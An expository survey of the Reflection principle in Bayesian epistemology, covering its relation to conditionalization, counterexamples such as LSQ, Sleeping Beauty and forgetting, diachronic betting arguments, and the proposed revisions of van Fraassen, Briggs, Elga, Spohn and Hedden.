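The first condition, knowledge of one's own credences, matters just as much. The man whom psychologists suspected of a slight Messiah complex violated synchronic reflection because he was unsure what his credences were. Suppose he is certain that he will learn nothing overnight and that his credences will not change. Then supposing that he will have a particular credence tomorrow amounts to supposing that he has it today, so he also violates Reflection, even though he is certain that he will conditionalize on true evidence.

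### Does either principle imply the other?

Van Fraassen claimed a simpler connection, that any agent that conditionalizes satisfies General Reflection, because it will later have one of the credences *p*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ) and its present credence is an average of these. He hoped this would support Reflection, although he denies that conditionalization is the only rational way to change one's mind. Reflection could then serve as a more lenient standard for people who sometimes change their opinions in other ways.

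Weisberg (2007), in *Conditionalization, Reflection, and Self-Knowledge*, denies that either Conditionalization or General Reflection entails the other. According to Briggs, the objection is that van Fraassen confuses the opinions an agent might actually come to have, which Conditionalization constrains, with those the agent *thinks* it might come to have, which General Reflection is about.

Suppose, for example, that the woman taking the test will conditionalize on her result, but wrongly expects to panic and be 95 per cent confident that she is infected, whatever the result. Her present credence of 0.5 is outside the range of credences she expects to have, so she violates General Reflection even though she always conditionalizes. Now suppose she expects to conditionalize but panics when she sees a negative result. She satisfied Reflection the day before, but she did not conditionalize.

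Briggs connects Conditionalization and Reflection by assuming that the agent knows how she will respond to evidence and what her credences are. Weisberg accepts such connections, but objects that they depend on poor assumptions about people's access to their own minds and are too loose for van Fraassen's purposes. Briggs's result illustrates the second objection, because it supports Reflection only for agents who are certain they will conditionalize. It doesn't support Reflection as an alternative for people who expect to do something else. Weisberg concludes that the two principles express largely independent norms, one about how opinions change and the other about what to think of one's future opinions.

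### Replacing self-knowledge with self-trust

An intuitive argument for Reflection is that if I believe I will reason well and gain information, I should expect my later opinions to be better than my present ones, and so defer to them. Bronfman points out that perfect access to one's own beliefs has no apparent relevance to this argument, although the formal derivations assume it. He proposes assuming self-trust instead, which is formally weaker and leads to a better statement of the intuitive argument.

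Briggs's proof can be adapted to show how such a replacement might work. Suppose the woman is unsure exactly what her credences are, but trusts them in the following sense. For each *E*ᵢ and each number *n*,

*p*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ and *p*₀(*A* | *E*ᵢ) = *n*) = *n*.

If she supposes that the result is positive and that her present credence in being infected given a positive result is *n*, her credence in being infected on that supposition is *n*. She is still certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence, so her credence tomorrow will be *n* if and only if her present credence in being infected given the true *E*ᵢ is *n*. This can happen in one way for each *E*ᵢ, and in each case self-trust makes her credence in being infected *n*. Her credence in being infected is therefore also *n* on the supposition that tomorrow's credence will be *n*, even if she doesn't know what her conditional credences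 are.

Perfect access implies this kind of self-trust, for the same reason it implies synchronic reflection. Self-trust does not imply perfect access if *A* ranges only over propositions about the outside world. If an agent also extends self-trust to propositions about its own credences, in every world of a finite model, it must again be certain that it knows what its credences are.

The adapted proof also shows why the man with the psychologists violates Reflection. He expects to conditionalize perfectly, but he does not trust the credences he will start from. Likewise, if the woman suspects that medical tests impress her too much, the suspected fault is already in her conditional credences, and conditionalizing will carry it into tomorrow's opinion. Trusting one's later credences therefore requires some trust in one's present credences as well as confidence in how one will respond to evidence.

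### Plans and accuracy

Huttegger's *In Defense of Reflection* (2013) defends Reflection without claiming that it applies in all circumstances. He says an agent's "anticipated" later credences could be either those it plans to adopt in response to what it learns or those it is certain it will have. On both readings, the agent considers its later credences from its present point of view, so Reflection does not directly constrain how the opinions it actually has at two different times relate. This fits Weisberg's separation of the principles.

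Huttegger's main argument is about accuracy and does not assume that the agent will conditionalize on anything. It applies even to someone who will spend the evening thinking about a subject and cannot list in advance what she might learn. Brian Skyrms calls this "black-box" learning. She only needs to be able to describe today the credences she might have afterwards.

Suppose that, given that her later credence in *A* will be *r*, her credence in *A* today is *x*. If she could choose any credence *y* to have in that case, the Brier penalty she should expect today is

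*x*(1 − *y*)² + (1 − *x*)*y*² = *x*(1 − *x*) + (*y* − *x*)².

The expected penalty is lowest when *y* = *x*. If *r* differs from *x*, she expects her later credence to be less accurate than it could be, by (*r* − *x*)². The woman who will move to 0.95 on a positive result expects a penalty of 0.1825, but she would expect 0.16 if she moved to 0.8 instead. She could make this correction without further evidence about the infection, by following the rule "when I find myself at 0.95, move to 0.8". Huttegger proves that the result holds for any estimate that depends only on the later credence, and extends it to a wide class of other measures of accuracy.

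This is a strong reason not to *plan* to violate Reflection, since anyone with such a plan can see a better one. It is a weaker reason not to *predict* that one will violate it. Someone who expects to be drunk this evening may know exactly how she should correct her drunken opinions and also know that she won't, but this gives her no reason to change what she thinks now.

Huttegger accepts this and treats a violation of Reflection as a sign that the agent does not expect to form its later opinions in an epistemically rational way. He likewise interprets the betting arguments for Reflection as revealing an inconsistency without showing how to remove it. This makes Reflection easier to defend, but it also means that an agent can violate Reflection without having made any mistake so far.

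### Deferring to the better-placed self

Spohn's proposal is to restrict Reflection and then add a second principle for the cases that the restriction leaves out. An agent should defer to its later credences only if it regards the change that leads to them as favourable, like learning something. If it regards the change as unfavourable, like forgetting or getting drunk, it should stick to its present credences when it supposes what the later ones will be. And once an unfavourable change has happened, it should defer to its *earlier* credences:

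*p*₁(*A* | *p*₀ = *π*) = *π*(*A*),

where *π* is a particular credence function that the agent might have had before the change.

Suppose a man has forgotten the day of his dentist appointment. He cannot coherently say, "I guess it's on Wednesday, but I think that yesterday I was sure it was on Tuesday." If he trusts what he believed yesterday, his guess about that belief should guide his guess about the appointment. More generally, his present credence should be an average of the credences he might have had before he forgot, weighted by how likely he thinks it is that he had each one.

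The backward-looking principle has to be limited to propositions about the outside world. If it also covered the man's present credences, he would have to defer to what he thought yesterday about them. Spohn shows that he would then have had to know yesterday exactly what he would think after forgetting.

Both principles require an agent to defer to whichever of its states it considers superior. Spohn thinks this covers every change, because an agent cannot regard a change in its opinions as neutral. If a man goes to bed firmly convinced that he will be healthy next year and wakes up equally convinced of the opposite, having learned nothing, the change must look arbitrary to him, and he will not trust it. Spohn also argues that truth is the only standard for comparing epistemic states, so competing standards cannot make two states incomparable.

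But many changes are mixed. Someone might learn that she has a meeting with the president on Friday just as she forgets that she had already agreed to meet the vice-president then. Spohn treats this as two changes, one favourable and one unfavourable. If the forgetting comes first, however, she should defer to the state she would have reached by learning about the new meeting without forgetting the old one, which is neither her initial state nor her final one. Spohn leaves open how to incorporate such counterfactual states into the theory.

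Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, helps with this case by requiring an agent to believe what she expects her later self would believe if that self also had the extra evidence she has now. The woman can defer to her later self about the president while adding what she knows today about the vice-president. This makes up for the information her later self has lost, but it still relies on that self to judge the combined evidence well.

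## When one expects one's later beliefs to be wrong

Suppose a woman knows that by this evening she will have taken LSQ, an imaginary drug that makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. She is certain that her credence in being able to fly will be 0.99, so Reflection requires it to be 0.99 now. But she should not be that confident now, because taking the drug is no evidence that she can fly. Christensen published the example in 1991, and other philosophers have added many more.

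Van Fraassen originally defended Reflection with an argument about bets, and Briggs points out that an argument of nearly the same form supports conditionalization. Anyone who dismisses van Fraassen's argument because of the LSQ case has to explain why the argument for conditionalization still works.

### How later beliefs go wrong

LSQ spoils a person's judgement, as the Sirens' song spoils that of Ulysses. On van Fraassen's reading of the story, Ulysses believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but also that once he hears the song he will expect steering towards them to bring peace and happiness. Judgement can also fail less dramatically. In an example of Patrick Maher's, a man is 90 per cent sure that his friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so eloquent that the man will end up certain of whatever Persi says. Reflection requires the man to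 be certain of heads on the supposition that he will end up certain of heads. A credence of 0.95 would be better, because there is a 90 per cent chance that Persi knows, and if Persi is guessing he will still be right half the time.

Forgetting is different because the later opinion may be reasonable. In William Talbott's example, a woman is eating spaghetti for dinner. She will later forget this meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten, so her credence that she had it tonight will be 0.1. That credence will be right given what she then remembers, but she would be foolish to adopt it now, while she is eating the spaghetti.

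Frank Arntzenius showed that the same problem can arise when nobody forgets anything. Some monks toss a fair coin to decide whether to take a man to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If they go by sea, they will replace his memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. The coin sends him through the mountains, and during the journey he is certain of his route. When he arrives, his memories will be accurate, but he would have the same ones if he had come by sea. His credence that he came through the mountains will therefore fall to one half.

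People can also lose track of the time. Elga describes a passenger without a watch who is 50 per cent confident that her train will come, and sure that if it comes, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes she will not know whether the hour is up. She might then be 40 per cent confident that the train is still on its way, 40 per cent that it is not coming and the hour is not up, and 20 per cent that it is not coming and the hour is up. She could have predicted this drop in her confidence that it will come, from 50 to 40 per cent, but that gave her no reason to be less confident at the start.

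The most famous case of this kind is Sleeping Beauty. On Sunday, experimenters put her to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Many philosophers think that when she wakes she should give equal credence to three possibilities: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. Her credence in heads is then 1/3. On Sunday it was 1/2, although she already knew it would be 1/3 on Monday.

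| | At the start | Later | Later, after learning the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The passenger's credence that the train will come | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 |
| Beauty's credence in heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Others think her credence in heads should stay at 1/2, because she learns nothing new when she wakes. On this view, the same problem arises later. If she divides the other half equally between the two tails days, and somebody then tells her that it is Monday, conditionalization raises her credence in heads to 0.5/0.75, or 2/3. She could have predicted this change on Sunday too.

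The experimenters erase one of Beauty's memories, but Halpern attributes her violation of Reflection mainly to asynchrony, which means that she cannot tell what time it is. The passenger's case supports him, because she forgets nothing and still violates Reflection. Elga also accepts Terence Horgan's diagnosis that Beauty has lost information about the time.

### Selling cheap and buying back dear

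The bets against someone who violates Reflection work like a pair of trades that together guarantee a loss. Van Fraassen imagines a boy, Pierino, who thinks one block is worth three marbles but knows that in a year he will think one marble is worth three blocks. He is willing to sell three marbles for one block now and to buy them back for nine blocks next year, which would leave him with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks.

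Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.2 that her credence in *A* will be 0.9 tomorrow. Her credence today in *A*, given that it will be 0.9 tomorrow, is only 0.5, so she violates Reflection. A bookie offers her three bets.

- Bet 1, today: she wins 50p if *A* is false and loses 50p if it is true. The bet is off unless her credence tomorrow is 0.9.
- Bet 2, today: she wins 32p if her credence tomorrow is 0.9, and loses 8p otherwise.
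- Bet 3, tomorrow: she wins 10p if *A* is true and loses 90p if it is false. The bookie offers this bet only if her credence is then 0.9.

She thinks each bet is fair when he offers it. If bet 1 is on, she considers *A* as likely as not. Bet 2 has an expected value of 0.2 × 32p − 0.8 × 8p, which is zero. If her credence tomorrow is 0.9, she will value bet 3 at 0.9 × 10p − 0.1 × 90p, which is also zero.

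| | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her credence becomes 0.9, *A* is true | −50p | +32p | +10p | −8p |
| Her credence becomes 0.9, *A* is false | +50p | +32p | −90p | −8p |
| Her credence does not become 0.9 | off | −8p | not offered | −8p |

Bets 1 and 3 amount to selling a £1 ticket on *A* for 50p today and buying it back for 90p tomorrow, which costs her 40p if her credence rises to 0.9. Bet 2 spreads this cost, so she loses 8p whatever happens. In general, if she has a credence of *d* that her later credence will be *r*, and a credence of *n* in *A* on that supposition, she loses *d*(*r* − *n*). If *n* is greater than *r*, the bookie takes the other side of each bet.

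The woman about to take LSQ is an extreme case. This morning she would sell, for next to nothing, a ticket that pays £1 if she can fly, and this evening she would pay 99p to buy it back.

Isaac Levi and Maher object that a sensible person would see the loss coming and refuse the early bets. Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered this objection. Van Fraassen considers whether Pierino could instead escape the loss by making the first trade and refusing the second. But if Pierino is going to refuse, he was wrong to think he would be willing to exchange marbles for blocks at the new rate.

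### Is it a defect to disagree with one's later self?

According to Briggs, Christensen accepts that the bets reveal an inconsistency, but only between opinions held at different times, which he denies is a defect. Christensen (2000), in *Diachronic Coherence vs. Epistemic Impartiality*, says that it is not irrational to believe something at one time and its negation at another. People do this constantly as they learn. A bookie can also make a guaranteed profit from two people who disagree, by buying a ticket on *A* from one for 50p and selling it to the other for 90p, and nobody concludes that either is irrational.

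Briggs thinks this goes too far, because it would also defeat the betting argument for conditionalization. People plan and draw inferences over time, so a person's earlier and later selves should be more coherent with each other than two strangers are. A person can change her mind, but she should not adopt a policy for doing so that makes no sense from her current point of view.

Briggs distinguishes bets that expose incoherence from bets that expose self-doubt, which is the suspicion that one's own beliefs are incoherent. Someone who believes both *A* and not-*A* is incoherent, while someone who believes that she believes both is self-doubting. The self-doubter must be wrong about something, because either she is mistaken about what she believes or one of her beliefs about *A* is false. But her belief about herself could be true, and she may have good evidence for it.

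Briggs tells the two kinds of bet apart by taking the bets that a person's actual credences lead her to accept and asking how they would turn out in other possible circumstances, including some in which her credences are different. The bets expose incoherence only if she loses in all of these circumstances.

If the woman's credence tomorrow is not 0.9, she makes only bets 1 and 2 and loses 8p. Those two bets would have won her 82p if her credence had been 0.9 and *A* had been false. If her credence does become 0.9, she makes all three bets, which together would have won her 2p if her credence had been something else and *A* had been true. Neither set of bets loses in all circumstances, so the bets show only that she doubts herself. Christensen used a similar argument to defend people who violate synchronic reflection.

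The test does not separate Reflection from conditionalization as cleanly as Briggs suggests. The bets against someone who will fail to conditionalize on *E* have the same structure, with "*E* is true" in place of "her credence tomorrow is 0.9". Briggs says that these bets lose in every circumstance, but considers only circumstances in which the person's evidence is the same, on the ground that she cannot be mistaken about it. Without this restriction, someone who did not learn *E*, and so made only the first two bets, could have won money on them if *E* had been true.

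A simpler contrast is more convincing. Violating conditionalization means changing one's mind in a way that one's earlier opinions did not support, while violating Reflection only means suspecting that one will. If somebody is going to force the woman to take LSQ, she is right to suspect that her mind will change in this way, and suspecting it makes her no less rational.

### Deferring to a later self with reservations

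If self-doubt can be reasonable, Reflection needs exceptions. Elga starts from the difference between deferring to someone's judgement and deferring to her information. Suppose he has been secretly seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who does not know this gives a 5 per cent chance of rain. He should not adopt her figure, but he can adopt the credence she would have if she knew about the seeding. His principle for a later self whose judgement one trusts, but which will have lost information, takes the same form:

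*p*₀(*A* | *p*₁ = *π*) = *π*(*A* | *X*).

Here *π* is a credence function that the agent might have later, and *X* is what it knows now but will not know then. The woman with the spaghetti will later have a credence of 0.1 that she ate it. Her later credence conditional on everything she can now see and taste is close to 1, and that is the credence she should have now. Some philosophers would exempt cases of forgetting from Reflection. Elga objects that this gives the agent no advice in such cases, even though its later opinions should still guide it.

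Losing track of the time needs a separate repair, which specifies the time on each side:

*p*₀(*A* | *p*₁ = *π*, and it is now *t*₀) = *π*(*A* | *X*, and it is now *t*₁).

The passenger's credence should therefore be 0.5, which is the credence she would have after 55 minutes if she knew that 55 minutes had passed. The principle also favours 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty. If her credence in heads on waking is 1/3, it becomes 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday, which matches her credence on Sunday. If it is 1/2 on waking and she leaves open that it is Tuesday, it becomes greater than 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday, and so no longer matches her credence on Sunday.

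Elga thinks an agent should rarely defer so completely to anyone's judgement. He would follow his forecaster if she predicted snow, but if she predicted that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she was crazy. He would conclude the same about his future self if he learned that he would come to believe it. How far to trust a particular judge depends on the subject, and Elga offers no general answer.

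#### Measuring the expected error

Briggs turns the theorem about conditionalizing on true evidence into a norm, Qualified Reflection. An agent must satisfy Reflection for *A* if it meets two conditions for every proposition *E* that might be its total new evidence:

- *p*₀(*p*₁(*A* | *E*) = *p*₀(*A* | *E*)) = 1, so it is certain that its credence in *A* given *E* will stay the same;
- *p*₀(*E* | *p*₁(*E*) = 1) = 1, so it is certain that it will accept *E* as evidence only if *E* is true.

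Forgetting the spaghetti and being taken in by Persi both violate the first condition. LSQ violates the first condition if it makes people overrate their evidence, and the second if it makes them hallucinate evidence that they can fly.

Whether the conditions hold depends on how the agent now regards the change. Briggs imagines someone deciding whether to enrol at a university where all the professors think that people may choose what to believe. The prospective student expects to leave 90 per cent confident that God exists. Reflection applies if she thinks the university will teach her to notice evidence she has been missing, but not if she thinks it will ruin her standards.

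Hardly anyone is certain of meeting both conditions, so Briggs adds a principle for everyone else, Distorted Reflection:

*p*₀(*A* | *p*₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r* − *D*ᵣ.

*D*ᵣ is the amount by which the agent expects a later credence of *r* to exceed what its evidence will support. It equals the average of *r* − *p*₀(*A* | *E* and *p*₁(*A*) = *r*) over every possible *E*, weighted by *p*₀(*E* | *p*₁(*A*) = *r*).

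Suppose Persi's friend will end up certain of heads. His evidence will be that Persi said "heads", which supports a credence of only 0.95, so *D*₁ is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. His present credence in heads, given that he will end up certain, should therefore be 0.95. The answer is the same if Persi talks faster when he is guessing. One report in ten is then fast and supports a credence of only 0.5, while the others support certainty, so *D*₁ is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

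The woman who may take LSQ can use the same method. Suppose a credence of 0.99 that she can fly would be justified only if God descended from the clouds and told her so. She gives that event a probability of 0.001, and on any other evidence her credence that she can fly would be 0.001. If she takes LSQ, she will believe that God has spoken whether or not he has.

| Credence that she will take LSQ | Expected excess, *D*₀.₉₉ | Credence in flying, supposing that she will be 99 per cent confident of it |
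|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.987 | 0.003 |

Her later confidence would be quite good evidence that she can fly if she is as unlikely to take the drug as to receive the divine message, but almost no evidence if she has an even chance of taking the drug.

Distorted Reflection follows from the axioms of probability alone, because *D*ᵣ is by definition the difference between *r* and the agent's conditional credence in *A*. It therefore cannot show that an agent's opinion of her later self is mistaken. Briggs compares it to Bayes's theorem, which is useful because it breaks a quantity that is hard to estimate into easier parts.

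#### "*p*, and I will believe that not-*p*"

For outright belief, the corresponding problem concerns the sentence in the title of Bovens (1995), *P and I will believe that not-p*. An agent that trusts its later beliefs cannot consistently believe both *p* and B₁¬*p*. Christensen describes Bovens's proposal as an alternative principle meant to keep what is reasonable in Reflection without its unacceptable consequences.

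A complete ban on believing something while expecting to disbelieve it later would be too strong. The traveller who expects to misread tomorrow's timetable is right about both the timetable and her later mistake. Her belief is defensible because she can say what will be wrong with her later opinion. It would be much stranger for her to believe *p* while expecting to reject it after learning more and reasoning well. A reasonable constraint would have to forbid this second kind of belief but permit the first.

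Bovens also suggested a borderline case. In Briggs's version, a scientist at a small-town university believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that her credence will fall to 0.01. Under Reflection, her current credence can be at most 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109.

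Briggs argues that if the scientist expects to conditionalize on true evidence, Reflection applies and she should already doubt her hypothesis, rather than stand by it until the contrary evidence arrives. This seems right, because the record of other small-town scientists already gives her evidence against it.

### Standing behind an opinion

Van Fraassen defends Reflection without adding exceptions. By 1995 he no longer relied on the betting argument, because it depends on a theory of decision that may be too simple. He starts instead from what people do when they express an opinion. Suppose a man proposes marriage, and the woman replies that she fully intends to marry him and that 78 per cent of such intentions lead to marriage. She may be sincere and the statistics correct, but he was asking her to commit herself, and she has treated her intention as evidence about what she will do.

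Van Fraassen holds that a person who expresses an opinion also commits herself to changing it only in ways she regards as rational. This view is a form of voluntarism. According to its rival, descriptivism, a person who says "rain seems 80 per cent likely to me" is merely describing her state of mind.

Van Fraassen imagines a scientist whose team discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, the view that everything is physical. The scientist is not a materialist, but he learns that his own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. Van Fraassen thinks he should say that, having been warned, he will take care to change his mind only for good reasons, rather than predict that he will become a materialist. This can be realistic. People who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains learn to discount the pain as the condition gets worse. The scientist can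 likewise notice his growing sympathy for materialism without accepting it as his considered opinion.

Van Fraassen says that if the deficiency is so severe that the scientist cannot do this, he will no longer have genuine opinions on the subject, just as he will have none when he is dead. What he says will not count as his opinion, so Reflection will not apply to it. The LSQ and Sirens cases are of this kind. If the scientist will still be in control of his opinions, he should commit himself to managing them well.

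That description is hard to accept in ordinary cases. A man who gets drunk and insists that he can drive seems to have a genuine opinion. Maher argues that someone can be sure that he will become overconfident after ten drinks and still regard the overconfidence as his own. Van Fraassen calls this example an unrealistic cliché, because ten drinks might make the man depressed instead, but he admits that less contrived cases are harder to dismiss.

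Forgetting needs a different answer, because the forgetful person is in control and reasons well. In van Fraassen's version of Talbott's example, he has a croissant for breakfast. He suggests that a year later he should have an opinion about how often he ate croissants at the time, but none about whether he had one that day. This satisfies Reflection but requires him to ignore good evidence. If he remembers that he had a croissant one morning in ten, his reason for a credence of 0.1 that he had one that day is much like the reason for a credence of 0.1 that an unseen roll of a ten-sided die landed on seven.

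Committing to something also differs from predicting it. A smoker can sincerely commit to quitting and still think, given her record, that she will probably fail. The commitment may require her to try, but it does not make her forecast wrong. Van Fraassen partly concedes this. He says he can imagine himself violating Reflection, much as people cheat on their taxes against their own moral standards, and that irrationality is human and normally permissible. But he still counts the violation as a lapse, whereas the smoker's forecast may be what her evidence supports.

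Green and Hitchcock (1994) argue in *Reflections on Reflection* that descriptivism can make sense of Reflection and that voluntarism is not especially well suited to doing so. According to Briggs, they take the principle to describe the beliefs of "Rational Joe", who usually weighs his evidence correctly, corrects his mistakes when he finds them, and expects to go on doing so. Joe knows he may overestimate the support for a claim tomorrow, but thinks he is just as likely to underestimate it. His expected errors cancel out, so he satisfies Reflection without promising anything.

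Briggs accepts that Joe satisfies Reflection but denies that other people should imitate him. Someone who knows she is prone to a fault she cannot correct would be unwise to trust her later opinions as Joe trusts his, just as a sinner would be unwise to copy the angels by never apologising. The counterexamples require only that a person take seriously the possibility that she will make a mistake, even if she never makes one.

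Van Fraassen's voluntarism also has a more permissive side. Kvanvig (1994), in *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, describes it as requiring anyone who follows a rule for revising her beliefs to follow a Bayesian one, but allowing her to be rational without following any rule. If a rational change of mind need not follow a rule, a commitment to change one's mind rationally may exclude very little. Kvanvig also argues that van Fraassen's case against non-Bayesian rules is unsound.

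### No requirements across time

Perhaps the search for a better version of Reflection is a mistake because agreement between one's beliefs at different times has no value in itself. Christensen considers the best case for thinking it does. He believes that India has more people than the United States but cannot remember how he learned it. If he gave up every belief whose source he had forgotten, he would lose much of what he has learned. This is a reason to keep old beliefs, so it does not support Reflection, which concerns future ones. Christensen thinks that even here his reason for keeping the belief is that he probably acquired it reliably. If he had formed a belief on a whim, such as that his unborn child was a girl, already holding it would be no reason to keep it.

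He tests the idea with an imaginary machine that finds a proposition about fish on which he and another person disagree, and replaces his belief with hers. He does not know which belief the machine will change, and has no reason to suspect any particular one. Still, he thinks it would be rational to use the machine whenever the other person is even slightly better informed about fish. If consistency with his earlier beliefs were valuable in itself, one would expect it sometimes to outweigh such a small advantage.

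Brian Hedden has developed this impartiality into a general view, which he calls Time-Slice Rationality. It makes two claims:

- What a person ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times.
- Any rational requirement on how she relates to her own past and future beliefs follows from principles that apply equally to other people's beliefs.

The first claim rules out conditionalization as a basic requirement, because conditionalization requires a person's new credences to depend on her old ones. A defender of the view can say that a person's credences should fit the evidence she has now. This gives a more natural account of forgetting. For Briggs, the woman who ends up with a credence of 0.1 in having eaten spaghetti has failed to conditionalize, even if the lapse is excusable, but she has done nothing wrong if only her present evidence matters.

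Reflection is compatible with the first claim, since it constrains only a person's present credences. It conflicts with the second claim, because it gives her later self an authority that it gives nobody else. The principle that survives is that she should defer to anyone she expects to be better informed and to reason well. If she is as confident in her friend's ability to read a noticeboard as in her own, she should defer as much to what her friend will believe after reading it as to what she would believe herself. Her later self often qualifies, since people usually learn more as time passes, but not if she expects to be drunk, forgetful or under the influence of LSQ. She can also decide whether to defer to some future person without first solving any puzzles about personal identity.

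Hedden's view has more trouble with changes of mind that have no cause. Spohn's example was the man who reversed his opinion about his future health overnight. If his evidence supports only one of the two opinions, Hedden's view implies that he is irrational either in the evening or in the morning. But if the evidence permits both, he is rational at each time and violates no requirement of the view. Briggs would object that nobody can plan a life on opinions that change like this. A defender of Hedden could reply that the evidence never permits both opinions, which is a strong claim, or that the man is no more irrational than two people who reach different conclusions from the same facts.
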